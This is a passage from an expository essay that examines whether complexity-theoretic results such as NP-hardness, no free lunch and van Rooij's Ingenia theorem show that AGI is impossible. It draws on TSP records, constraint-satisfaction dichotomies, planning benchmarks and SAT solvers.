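Approximation often saves far more computation than any of these. For the travelling salesman problem, Branwen cites an exact solution for 85,900 cities and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. He dates the second result to 2007.

According to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, the "cities" are points in a chip-design problem from Bell Laboratories, and a program called Concorde finished computing the exact solution in 2005/06. The method described earlier for the driver with 30 customers, which stores the best route for each set of customers already visited, would have to handle 2⁸⁵⁹⁰⁰ sets here, a number with almost 26,000 digits.

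The date of the world tour needs correcting. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, only the lower bound dates from June 2007, when Concorde established that no tour could be shorter than 7,512,218,268 metres. By the lengths listed there, the gap between the best known tour and that bound first fell to 0.0474 per cent in October 2011, when Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University found a shorter tour. Helsgaun lowered it to 0.0471 per cent in February 2021, and in October 2025 Yuichi Nagata found the current record, which is only 44 metres shorter than Helsgaun's. At most about 3,500 kilometres could still be saved on a journey of 7.5 million kilometres.

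Concorde gets its lower bounds by relaxing the problem. In a real tour, each link between two stops is either used or unused, which can be written as 1 or 0. Concorde also allows fractions, as long as the values of the links at each stop add up to two. The shortest solution to this easier problem is never longer than the shortest real tour. The program then adds more rules that every real tour satisfies, which raises the bound. When this stops helping, it splits the problem into cases, such as tours that use a certain link and tours that don't. It discards a case once the lower bound for that case is at least the length of the best tour already known.

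Finding a good tour can be much easier than proving that it is the best. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes how Helsgaun received the distances between 81,998 South Korean bars in December 2024. An hour later he had a tour 0.09 per cent longer than the shortest, and by the next day he had the shortest. Proving that it was the shortest took three months and about 44 processor-years. In the chip problem, a 1991 tour was already within 0.1 per cent of the optimum that Concorde established some 15 years later, according to University of Waterloo records.

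These results undermine the inference that an NP-hard problem is hopeless at any useful size, but they do not show that every instance is easy. Solving a tour of 49,687 British pubs exactly took about 250 processor-years, far more than the larger Korean problem took, and the Waterloo account leaves open whether its methods worked on the Korean bars just by luck.

### More hardware and small advantages

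Branwen objects to premise 3 because complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two agents may face the same growth in difficulty while one runs far faster, has better code or owns more computers. How much these advantages help depends on how quickly the difficulty grows. A computer a million times faster can handle problems a thousand times larger if the time grows as n², and a hundred times larger if it grows as n³. If the time grows as 2ⁿ, it can add only 20 to n. Premise 3 is close to correct for problems with this exponential growth, so hardware alone is not enough for Branwen's case, and he also needs his objection to premise 1.

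His replies to premises 4 and 5 do not depend on complexity. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent gains a great deal by removing the last one or two per cent of waste from its routes. In chess, the Komodo program's 2016 rating and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating imply that Komodo would score about 94 per cent against him. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Advantages can also compound over time, as investment returns do. Against step 7, he adds that people could copy a human-level program onto as many computers as they had, so AI could transform society without outdoing people at any single task.

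Premises 4 and 5 matter little for the date of AGI, but they show how large the gap is between a theorem about running time and a forecast about the world. Branwen concludes that to derive a limit on AI from computation, one must connect the performance of algorithms to capabilities, and those capabilities to results on actual tasks.

### The limits apply to people too

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in a passage that Branwen quotes, observes that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains too, so we can't infer from it any difference between people and machines. Robots trying to defeat humanity would not have to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. They would only need heuristics less imperfect than the ones people got from evolution. An AGI needs even less, because it only has to match people.

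Aaronson says this despite being nearly certain that P ≠ NP, as he explains in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*. His *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) surveyed proposals for solving NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP) with soap bubbles, quantum computers and other physical devices, and he did not believe that any would do so efficiently. If he is right, brains can't solve them efficiently either, so people who handle a task that looks intractable in theory must be relying on easy instances, useful structure or approximate answers. A machine might use these too.

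The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a related point. An NP-hardness result concerns a family of problems with instances of unlimited size. It does not rule out handling a particular instance by noticing a regularity in it, approximating the answer, or avoiding the need to solve it. For any single instance, there is a very fast program that prints the answer, and the difficulty lies in finding it.

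This reply is strongest for one-off problems, such as designing a particular engine. A delivery company faces a new round every morning, so it needs a method for a family of problems. But its rounds are limited in size, and a theorem about growth is not enough to determine how long it will take to plan a round of 200 customers. A commenter on the post objected that approximations introduce uncertainty that accumulates, and that nobody can compute how other people will react to a plan. Both are real difficulties for artificial planners, and human planners face them too.

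### Real problems are not drawn at random

The no free lunch theorem needs a different answer because it does not depend on NP-hardness. It averages performance over all possible functions, and the functions that occur in practice are a very unusual sample of these.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) made this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure from Legg's proof. At most one in a million random strings has a description 21 or more bits shorter than itself, so random labels in a data set would almost certainly be incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues proved that no classifier of limited size could do appreciably better than chance on a large enough data set with random labels.

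They then tested real data. A trained network assigns a probability to each possible label, and a standard coding method gives shorter codes to more probable labels. These codes and a compressed copy of the network together describe all the labels in a dataset. For most of the tables they tried, and for two well-known collections of small images, this description was much shorter than a plain list of the labels. Real labels are therefore very unlike the random ones that dominate the average in the theorem.

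A further experiment bears on whether different domains share structure. Goldblum and colleagues took tables from domains such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the results to small convolutional networks. These networks are designed for photographs and assume that neighbouring pixels are related, which is meaningless here. They still predicted well. A mathematical bound explains most of this success by the simplicity of what the networks learned:

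error on new cases ≤ error in training + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest self-contained program for the learned rule, n is the number of examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. A rule of 1,000 bits learned from 100,000 examples will, with 99 per cent probability, have an error rate on new cases at most six percentage points above its error rate in training.

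Language models are also biased toward simplicity. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Its predecessor, GPT-2, tended to produce simple sequences even before training, when its parameters were random.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no free lunch theorems are not an argument against automating much of machine learning. Their evidence supports this, because a preference for simple rules helps in many domains without being rebuilt for each one. But a vision network that predicts airline delays well may not be the best tool for that task. A shared preference for simplicity may be enough to make learning possible, even if much of the knowledge needed for expert performance still differs between domains.

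### Why the world might suit neural networks

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) looked to physics to explain this simplicity. They started from a count much like Ginsberg's. A typical function from n yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output takes 2ⁿ bits to describe. With more than 260 inputs, that is more than the number of atoms in the universe. Yet networks with a few million parameters classify photographs with a million pixels.

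Their explanation is that physical laws tend to produce functions with short descriptions. The equations usually involve products of only two to four variables. Things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and the same laws hold at different places and times. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a recording of air pressure at n successive moments. A description of its probabilities that involves products of at most two readings needs (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 parameters, or 501,501 for a thousand readings. If only neighbouring readings interact, 2,000 are enough, and if the rule is also the same at every moment, three are enough.

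Physical processes also build complex things in a series of simpler steps. In principle, a network with many layers can undo such a process one step at a time. Depth can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed. Lin and colleagues proved that multiplying n numbers in a network with a single hidden layer takes at least 2ⁿ neurons, while a deep network can multiply them in pairs, using about four neurons for each multiplication. For 100 numbers, the deep network needs a few hundred neurons and the single-layer network needs at least 10³⁰.

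The argument is more convincing for images and sound than for text such as contracts. Lin and colleagues admit that simple laws can produce very complicated data when some variables are hidden or observed only in scrambled form. They simply expect drawings, text and music made by people to resemble the natural data that inspired them more than they resemble random functions. This is plausible and consistent with the later success of language models, but no law of physics implies it.

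### Problems that stay hard

Cryptography depends on problems that appear to be hard on almost every instance. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tried 10¹⁸ a second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. Designers choose a cipher that they believe no attack can break fast enough to matter, and users pick their keys at random, so an attacker can't count on an easy instance. P ≠ NP would not guarantee that secure ciphers exist, because it concerns only the worst case, while a secure cipher needs every fast attack to fail on nearly all keys. Nobody has proved that such ciphers exist, though cryptographers have strong practical reasons to believe they do.

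Ciphers also show that the argument from simplicity is incomplete. A short program and a short key can generate billions of digits, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the output is low, yet no known practical method predicts the next digit noticeably better than chance. As Lin and colleagues note, cryptographers aim for patterns that look random. To be learnable in practice, data must therefore have a pattern that a feasible learner can find, as well as a short description. The data sets in the compression experiments by Goldblum and colleagues meet this stricter test, because trained networks did the compressing.

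Approximate solutions can also be NP-hard to find. Deciding whether a round trip can visit each of n towns exactly once using only existing roads is NP-hard. Suppose we assign a distance of 1 to every pair of towns joined by a road, and 1,000n to every other pair. The shortest tour of all the towns then has length n if such a trip exists, and more than 1,000n if it doesn't. A program that always found a tour at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest would therefore determine whether the trip exists. The same construction works for any fixed factor, so guaranteeing even a very loose approximation is NP-hard when distances can be arbitrary.

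Distances on maps are constrained, because going from A to B through C is never shorter than going directly, and good approximation methods exploit this. Fares and travel times, however, can differ by direction. According to Nautilus' *One Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home*, researchers long had no efficient method with a guarantee for that version of the problem, until three computer scientists announced one. The method had been missing because nobody had found the right idea, not because a theorem ruled it out.

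Worst cases also matter when an opponent chooses the instance. Branwen mentions that attackers can overload a system that uses quicksort by sending it the lists that quicksort sorts most slowly. An AI that works in computer security or plays against a determined rival can't assume that its problems will be typical.

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is.*, Keith Adams (2026) builds a broader argument on such problems. Adams, who was starting the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, contends that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because it has no technical definition. Hardness has one, and it applies to any program, however clever. He argues that a superintelligence would face hard problems just as people do, and that engineers who want barriers around AI should build them from such problems, as cryptographers do. His essay appears on the website of Pebblebed, an investment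 firm, and opposes drastic restrictions on AI research, so he is not disinterested on policy.

The mathematical part of his essay is sound for ciphers, but he extends it to problems in general without separating the worst case from the average case. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, for which programs have found optimal tours of more than 80,000 stops. Even strong ciphers keep an intruder out only if there is no other way in. Branwen lists ways the US National Security Agency got around encryption, such as intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and installing back doors. *10 quick takes about AGI* likewise predicts that some ciphers will defeat even a superintelligence, but questions whether this would limit it much in practice.

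### What is left of step 1

The argument against AGI depends on a narrower question than the one Adams asks. A superintelligence may run into hard problems that also stop people, but AGI only has to do work that people already do. For step 1 to count against AGI, a defender of the argument would have to name a human task whose ordinary instances are intractable even when a good approximate answer is enough, and explain how brains manage it. Breaking codes by brute force does not qualify, because people can't do it either.

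Step 1 is still true of search that uses no knowledge of its problem, which is enough to support step 2. But it gives no reason to think that ordinary human work requires such a search once a system has the right knowledge or habits. The system still has to acquire them, and human competence does not show how hard that is for a machine. A compact network that drafts good contracts might exist even if no practical training method could find it. Lin and colleagues set this question aside and consider only what networks can represent and how many neurons that takes. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) responds to their work by arguing that the interesting question is how networks find the functions that work.

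## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

Even if a compact program for human-level work exists, someone has to find it. Most AI developers now look for it by training a system on examples of what people write and do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to have proved that no feasible training method can produce human-like or human-level AI, even from perfect data. They call this result the Ingenia theorem, after the fictional engineer in their thought experiment.

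In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the theorem shows only that no feasible method can learn every pattern that data might contain. On his reading, human behaviour could still be one of the patterns a machine can learn.

### The engineer's task

Ingenia wants to build a program that behaves like a person. Ingenia can collect examples that pair a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, such as a question and an answer. The examples come from a probability distribution D, which human cognition generates. They contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

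Situations and behaviours are strings of 0s and 1s, and a situation has n bits. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that a person might show in situation s. A program that picks behaviours at random is then human-like with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. It is to find a program of at most K bits, where K is the available memory, for an algorithm A such that

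Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where s comes from D. The training method only has to succeed with probability δ(n).

Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be non-negligible, meaning that for large n they are at least 1/nᵈ for some constant d. With n = 100 and d = 2, that minimum is one in 10,000. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, the program has to be right 50.01 per cent of the time, and training may fail on 9,999 attempts out of 10,000.

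Van Rooij and colleagues set such modest requirements because they wanted a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. If the problem is intractable even with these requirements and perfect data, they reason, it must be harder still with messy data. They also assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable algorithm exists, and they allow that it may run fast. Their argument concerns only the difficulty of finding it.

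### How the proof works

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives a size limit k and a supply of examples (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. It also has a guarantee that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. The permitted margin shrinks almost exponentially, and for n = 100 it can be as small as 10⁻¹⁹.

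The computer has to say which case holds. The two cases are almost as different as they could be, yet Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that telling them apart is NP-hard, in the sense that a fast method for this would give a fast method, using random choices, for every problem in NP.

Now suppose that someone has a fast learning method M for AI-by-Learning. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

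1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Call each string x a situation and each bit y a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M on the examples to get a program A.
3. Repeat this many times, because M may usually fail. If each run succeeds with probability one in 10,000, the chance that 100,000 runs all fail is about one in 22,000.
4. Test every program on fresh examples and keep the best one. Ten billion examples for each program are plenty to tell 50.01 per cent from 50 per cent.
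5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so M will almost certainly find one that passes the test. In the chance case, no program of the permitted size can pass. The steps together take polynomial time, so a fast M would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Concluding that M cannot exist requires assuming that some problems in NP have no fast randomised algorithm. Computer scientists write this as NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time using random choices, with a small chance of error. The assumption implies P ≠ NP. Like P ≠ NP, it is widely believed but unproved, as Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*.

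The difficulty in Hirahara's proof depends on the size limit. In the perfect cases that the proof uses, the hidden rule is linear, meaning y depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits of x is odd or even. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a rule that fits the examples, but deciding whether a short program can express such a rule is hard. Any linear rule fits into roughly n bits, one for each position in x. Hirahara's hard cases are therefore those where the limit is below about n, so the whole program must be shorter than the description of a single situation. Large language models, by contrast, are far longer than any text people give them to read. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia buy more memory, and in these cases a little more would solve the problem.

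Learning arbitrary patterns probably remains hard even without a tight size limit. As Hirahara explains, cryptographic assumptions imply that there are efficiently computable rules that no fast learner can learn, even one that may output programs of any practical length. Nobody has derived this from P ≠ NP alone, and there are known obstacles to doing so.

### Conclusions about AGI and cognitive science

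Van Rooij and colleagues define AGI as human-level AI that can apply any belief to any new problem. They conclude that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future, and write that any system engineers build within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They extend this to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because people can apply each of these to an unlimited range of situations. They call existing systems decoys, which look human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones.

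This goes further than the six-step argument, which leaves open the possibility that engineers could slowly reach AGI one domain at a time. Van Rooij and colleagues rule that out too. If engineers could quickly model each capacity and quickly combine the models, they could quickly build the whole, which contradicts the theorem. So either modelling the capacities or combining the models must be intractable.

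Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing systems miss even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to believe if taken literally. Suppose the behaviours are typed replies of 100 characters. Random characters would almost never form a reply that a person might give, so a program that answers one question in a thousand sensibly beats chance by a wide margin. Language models do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues add that AI will stay wrong "in exponentially many situations", but a highly accurate program can still be wrong in that many. There are about 10³⁰ possible situations of 100 bits, and a program that handles 99 per cent of them correctly still gets about 10²⁸ wrong.

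Their main concern is cognitive science. They object to what they call makeism, the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it, or even that it is necessary. They would rather use computation as a tool for theory, for example to check whether a proposed mental process would take a brain too long. Some of this advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Two sorting programs can put a list in the same order by different steps, and similarly a machine that behaves like a person need not work like one. A Radboud University article about van Rooij and Guest's work makes the same point with tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood them. An AGI could likewise succeed without explaining the human mind.

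### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy argues that the symbol D changes meaning during the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the formal version, D can be any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample, and their appendix requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution".

The change happens in step 1 of the reduction, which relabels arbitrary strings as situations and behaviours. Human behaviour is much less arbitrary. The photographs people respond to have a layered structure, and the chess moves people make obey the rules of the game. A method could learn from data like these and still fail on Hirahara's strings. Such a method would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so it could exist without contradiction.

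If D is arbitrary, the proof can work, but AI-by-Learning is then just the general problem of learning a function from examples. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work that some functions are not learnable.

He also shows that the same reasoning would make learning to classify photographs intractable. The mathematics stays the same if "AGI" is replaced with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, yet a neural network learned to classify these photographs in 2012. The photographs have a limited size, while the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit. A defender might use this difference to exempt image recognition from the theorem, but the situations in which people act are also limited in size, so AGI would be exempt too.

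The theorem also can't be defended as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because the engineer's task isn't easier in every respect. Clean data and a low bar for success make it easier, but requiring the method to work for every distribution makes it harder, possibly very much harder.

Van Rooij described the result more cautiously before the paper was published. According to a report on her talk by the Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024), she said that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The abstract of the published paper does not include this qualification. An assumption about how human cognition works would narrow the possible distributions, which is close to what Guerzhoy asks for.

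*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's rebuttal in 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply, but some of them still rely on the conclusion. In a list of traps for psychologists who work with AI, van Rooij and Guest tell readers that AI systems are decoys and cannot scale. They reason that people build these systems in months or years, far too little time to solve an intractable problem. This assumes that the theorem covers the problem developers face, which Guerzhoy disputes.

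### An easy part of a hard problem

A well-known pair of problems in logic shows why the disputed step fails. Suppose a host is choosing guests under conditions such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "leave out Bob or leave out Carol". Deciding whether some guest list meets all the conditions is called satisfiability, or SAT. It is NP-hard in general and remains so when each condition mentions only three people. If each condition mentions only two, the problem is called 2-SAT, and a computer can solve it quickly even with a million conditions.

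SAT's intractability does not show that 2-SAT is intractable, even though every 2-SAT problem is also a SAT problem. To prove that a restricted problem is hard, one has to translate a known hard problem into instances of the restricted one. Computer scientists can do this for conditions with three people by splitting longer conditions and adding imaginary guests, but they cannot do it efficiently for conditions with two people unless P equals NP.

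In the same way, a proof about human-like AI would have to turn each instance of Perfect-vs-Chance into examples that people could have produced. The Ingenia proof only renames the strings. Human behaviour might resemble 2-SAT or the version with three people, which is as hard as the general problem, and the comparison does not show which.

### What a valid proof would need

A valid proof would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, because, as Guerzhoy points out, nobody can reduce a mathematical problem to one that has no rigorous definition. The proof would also have to cover a whole family of distributions, perhaps one for every language and culture that people could develop, and show that no fast method can learn them all. A single fixed distribution would not be enough, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that a human-like algorithm exists, so a trivial "learner"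 could ignore its data and print that algorithm. Similarly, for any single instance of a hard problem, there is a fast program that just prints the answer.

Someone might instead look for a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. For example, people can carry out algorithms whose results are very difficult to predict. Guerzhoy gives the extreme case of a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. Neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key.

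Less contrived examples have another problem. People have limited working memory and often need pen and paper to carry out an algorithm. If the training data include their intermediate steps, the algorithm may be much easier to learn. If the data include Python code for it, learning it is probably tractable. To repair the proof, someone would have to find a part of human behaviour that matters for human-level AI and remains unlearnable under these conditions.

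Guerzhoy grants that inductive bias is not directly at issue in the published proof, which covers learners of every design. But a proof about human data would also have to rule out a learner whose bias happens to suit human behaviour as well as convolutional networks suit photographs. To apply in practice, it would have to show that ordinary human data are hard to learn, and not only the worst case in the family.

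None of this shows that learning human-level behaviour is tractable. Guerzhoy says he has not proved it, and he accepts that we may never find an inductive bias suited to AGI. Children learn to talk and act like people from a modest amount of experience, but they start with a brain that evolution shaped, and a machine might need an equally good starting point.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues for optimism on the grounds that if producing beings with human-level language were intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. There is a third possibility, however, because a natural process with a great deal of time could solve one instance of limited size even if the problem is intractable in general.

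Some theorists have tried to explain why machine learning succeeds. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow observes that training data often come from processes so complicated that nobody can efficiently calculate the probability of each outcome. The trained models use simpler distributions, whose probabilities a computer can calculate, and represent much of what they cannot compute as random. A weather forecaster does something similar by giving a 30 per cent chance of rain without tracking every droplet. Like Lin and colleagues, however, Fortnow does not address how training finds such models.

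## How scattered are the domains in which search is tractable?

Step 3 of the argument is that the structure that makes one domain tractable does not carry over to another. No one can prove or refute this for domains as loosely defined as contract law and protein folding. But for some large families of formal problems, computer scientists know which problems are tractable and which methods solve them, and these results only partly support the claim.

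### Schaefer's six easy cases

In a constraint satisfaction problem, the task is to give each variable a value so that every constraint holds. Timetabling and map colouring have this form, and so does the host's problem of choosing guests under conditions. Researchers sort these problems by their constraint language Γ, the list of constraint types a problem may use (Chen, 2006, *A Rendezvous of Logic, Complexity, and Algebra*). CSP(Γ) is the problem of deciding whether a given set of such constraints has a solution. For the host, each person is a variable with two values, invited or not, and Γ might allow only conditions that mention two people.

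In 1978 Thomas Schaefer determined how hard CSP(Γ) is for every finite language Γ over two values. *A Topological Version of Schaefer's Dichotomy Theorem* (2023) lists the six cases in which a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time. The problem is NP-complete for every other such language.

| Kind of condition | Example | Fast method |
|---|---|---|
| Holds if nobody comes | "Ann or Bob stays away" | Invite nobody |
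| Holds if everybody comes | "Ann, Bob or Carol comes" | Invite everybody |
| Horn | "If Ann and Bob come, Carol comes" | Start with nobody and add only guests who have to come |
| Dual Horn | "If Ann comes, Bob or Carol comes" | Start with everybody and remove only guests who have to stay away |
| Two people | "Ann or Bob comes" | Follow chains of forced choices |
| Parity | "An even number of Ann, Bob and Carol come" | Solve simultaneous equations by Gaussian elimination |

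All the host's conditions must fit the same row. The table initially seems to be good evidence for step 3, because the methods have little in common. A programmer who had written the elimination method would have to start again to handle chains of forced choices.

### Why two people are easier than three

One of Chen's formulas, with the letters changed, shows how the chains work:

(¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬d ∨ b)

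Here ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", and the letters a to d mean that Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan come. Each bracket mentions two people, so deciding whether one of them comes either satisfies the bracket or determines whether the other comes. If Ann comes, the first bracket requires Bob to come and the second requires him to stay away, so Ann has to stay away. If Bob comes, Carol has to come, and then Dan has to come too. Dan's coming requires only that Bob come, and he is already coming.

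The host can test one chain at a time instead of trying combinations. If a chain ends in a contradiction, its first choice was wrong. If it ends without one, every condition that mentions anyone in the chain already holds, so the host can keep those choices for good. With n people, there are at most 2n chains to try.

Now suppose the host adds the condition "Ann, Bob or Carol comes". If Ann stays away, Bob or Carol must come, but the host doesn't know which, and this new condition may clash with others later. The host has to guess, and may make many more guesses before discovering that the first was wrong. This explains only why chains stop working. But the three-person problem is also NP-complete, so no other fast method can solve it either, unless P equals NP.

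### One property behind all the tractable cases

The six cases look less like unrelated exceptions when we consider how to combine solutions. Suppose the host has three guest lists that meet all the conditions, and makes a fourth by inviting everyone who appears on at least two of them. If each condition involves two people, the fourth list also works. For example, if the condition is "Ann or Bob comes", each of the three lists includes at least one of them, so at least two lists must include the same person, who is therefore on the fourth list.

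The vote can fail when a condition mentions three people. A list with only Ann, a list with only Bob and a list with only Carol all satisfy "Ann, Bob or Carol comes", but each name is on only one of the three lists, so nobody is invited by majority vote.

*Generalized Satisfiability Problems via Operator Assignments* (2017) gives a combining rule for each of the other cases. For Horn conditions, the people who appear on both of two valid lists make another valid list. For parity conditions, so do the people who appear on an odd number of three valid lists, because three even numbers add up to an even number. *Contested Cluster Selectors* (2026) treats these rules as the algebraic reason the fast methods exist. There are only six rules because Emil Post's older classification of yes-or-no operations shows that any rule that does more than copy or reverse a single list can be used to build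 one of the six. *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026) uses this classification in a short proof of Schaefer's theorem.

In 2017 two mathematicians independently extended this result to variables with any finite number of values: Andrei Bulatov in *A dichotomy theorem for nonuniform CSPs* (2017) and Dmitriy Zhuk in *A Proof of the CSP Dichotomy Conjecture* (2017). A finite constraint language is tractable if some rule f combines solutions into new solutions and satisfies

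f(y, x, …, x) = f(x, y, x, …, x) = … = f(x, …, x, y)

for all values x and y. If no such rule exists, the problem is NP-complete.

The equation means that if all the solutions except one agree about a variable, the rule gives the same result whichever one disagrees. Majority voting passes this test because it always returns the value the others share, and the parity rule passes because it always returns the value that differs. A rule that copies the first solution fails, as it should, because copying works for every constraint language and so can't distinguish the easy ones. A suitable rule exists for colouring a map with two colours but not with three.

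According to *A simplified proof of the CSP Dichotomy Conjecture and XY-symmetric operations* (2024), the essential part of each proof of the conjecture is a single polynomial-time algorithm that works for all the tractable languages. This is a counterexample to the idea that different structures always need different methods, since in principle nobody has to write elimination for one language and chains of choices for another.

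However, two languages can each have a combining rule without having one in common. Suppose the host may use both Horn conditions and two-person conditions. To require that Ann, Bob or Carol comes, the host uses two-person conditions to add an imaginary guest for each of them, who comes exactly when the real one stays away. The host then adds the Horn condition "at least one of the imaginary guests stays away", which holds exactly when at least one of the real three comes. The same method produces every condition on three people, so the two easy languages together make an NP-complete problem. A system that handles two kinds of structure perfectly may still fail on a problem that mixes them.

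A problem that mixes different kinds of constraints can still be easy if only a few variables connect the parts. *Discovering Archipelagos of Tractability for Constraint Satisfaction and Counting* (2015) studies problems that split into separate tractable pieces once a small set of variables, called a backdoor, has been given values. If twelve guests connect a family whose conditions all mention two people with a club whose conditions all concern parity, then each of the 2¹² = 4,096 ways to decide about those twelve leaves two separate easy problems. *Backdoors to Tractable Valued CSP* (2016) notes that backdoors into such mixtures can be much smaller than backdoors into any single tractable language. For ordinary constraints of limited size, algorithms can also find these backdoors in time that grows explosively only with the size of the backdoor.

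### Planning

Theorists have no comparable map of planning. Bylander's three easy cases seemed to need different algorithms, and researchers have since added many more tractable classes. Hoffmann's *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (2014) compared the known classes with some of the simplest benchmark domains used to test planners. In Logistics, vehicles deliver packages. In Miconic-STRIPS, a lift carries passengers. In Simple-TSP, the task is to make a round of visits in which every trip costs the same, and in Movie, it is to prepare to watch a film.

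Bylander's cases cover none of these four domains. Many later classes require each action to change only one thing, which excludes all four domains except Logistics. For example, rewinding the film also resets the counter. Patrik Haslum's techniques for simplifying a planning problem step by step had the best coverage, solving three of the four domains and two others.

Hoffmann covered all four domains with a single criterion, so tractable planning domains may be less scattered than they seem. The criterion concerns h⁺, an estimate that many planners approximate to guide their search. h⁺ is the number of actions in the shortest plan if whatever becomes true is assumed to stay true, so that a truck driven from London to Leeds counts as being in both cities. A planner that always heads for lower values can get stuck in a local minimum, a state from which every path to a lower value first passes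 through a higher one.

Hoffmann had earlier proved by hand that 12 benchmark domains, including Logistics, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and a domain about changing a wheel, have no local minima. He then found a general reason that applies to some of them. A domain has no local minima if the dependencies between its variables never form a loop and every change can be undone without new preconditions. A program based on extensions of this result gave strong guarantees for 8 of the 12 domains. Obstacles also recur across domains. In three transport domains, local minima arise because vehicles use up fuel.

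In his experiments two general planners, FF and LAMA, solved about 85 and 90 per cent of the benchmark tasks. Even where the program could not certify any of ten sampled states, the planners solved about three-quarters of the tasks. Planning researchers designed these benchmarks, and people had written out every action and condition in advance, as they did for the General Problem Solver. Still, the planners did not need a new search method for each domain.

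Haslum and Corrêa (2024) show in *The Universal PDDL Domain* that a domain-specific method sometimes cannot help at all. In PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, a domain description gives the kinds of object, fact and action, and a problem description adds the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Haslum and Corrêa wrote a domain with one action, "apply". In a problem in this domain, the objects are the facts and actions of another planning problem, and the starting state records which facts each of those actions needs, adds and deletes. Applying an action then has the same effect as performing it in the original problem.

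Any planning problem with a full list of its concrete facts and actions can therefore become an instance of this one domain. A strategy for the domain would have to be a general planner, so no specialised strategy can be more efficient. The translation can make a problem's description exponentially longer, because most domains describe actions in general terms and the translation has to list every concrete action. Haslum and Corrêa argue that no universal PDDL domain can avoid this.

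The construction is artificial, but it exposes a weakness in step 3. Calling a set of problems a domain does not guarantee that they share any useful structure. Haslum and Corrêa also observe that when researchers prove a restricted class of domains tractable, they typically use one algorithm that works for every domain in the class. Domains and methods therefore need not correspond one to one.

### Why do SAT solvers work so well?

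Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check chip designs, analyse software and make plans. A modern solver gives a variable a value and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new condition that prevents the same mistake, adds it to the formula and returns to an earlier choice. This technique is called conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that such solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete.

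Researchers first looked for an explanation in random formulas. If each condition mentions three variables chosen at random, formulas with few conditions per variable usually have solutions that are easy to find. With many conditions per variable, contradictions tend to appear sooner. Running times peak near 4.27 conditions per variable, where formulas change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. But *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports that this ratio is of little use for judging how hard industrial formulas are.

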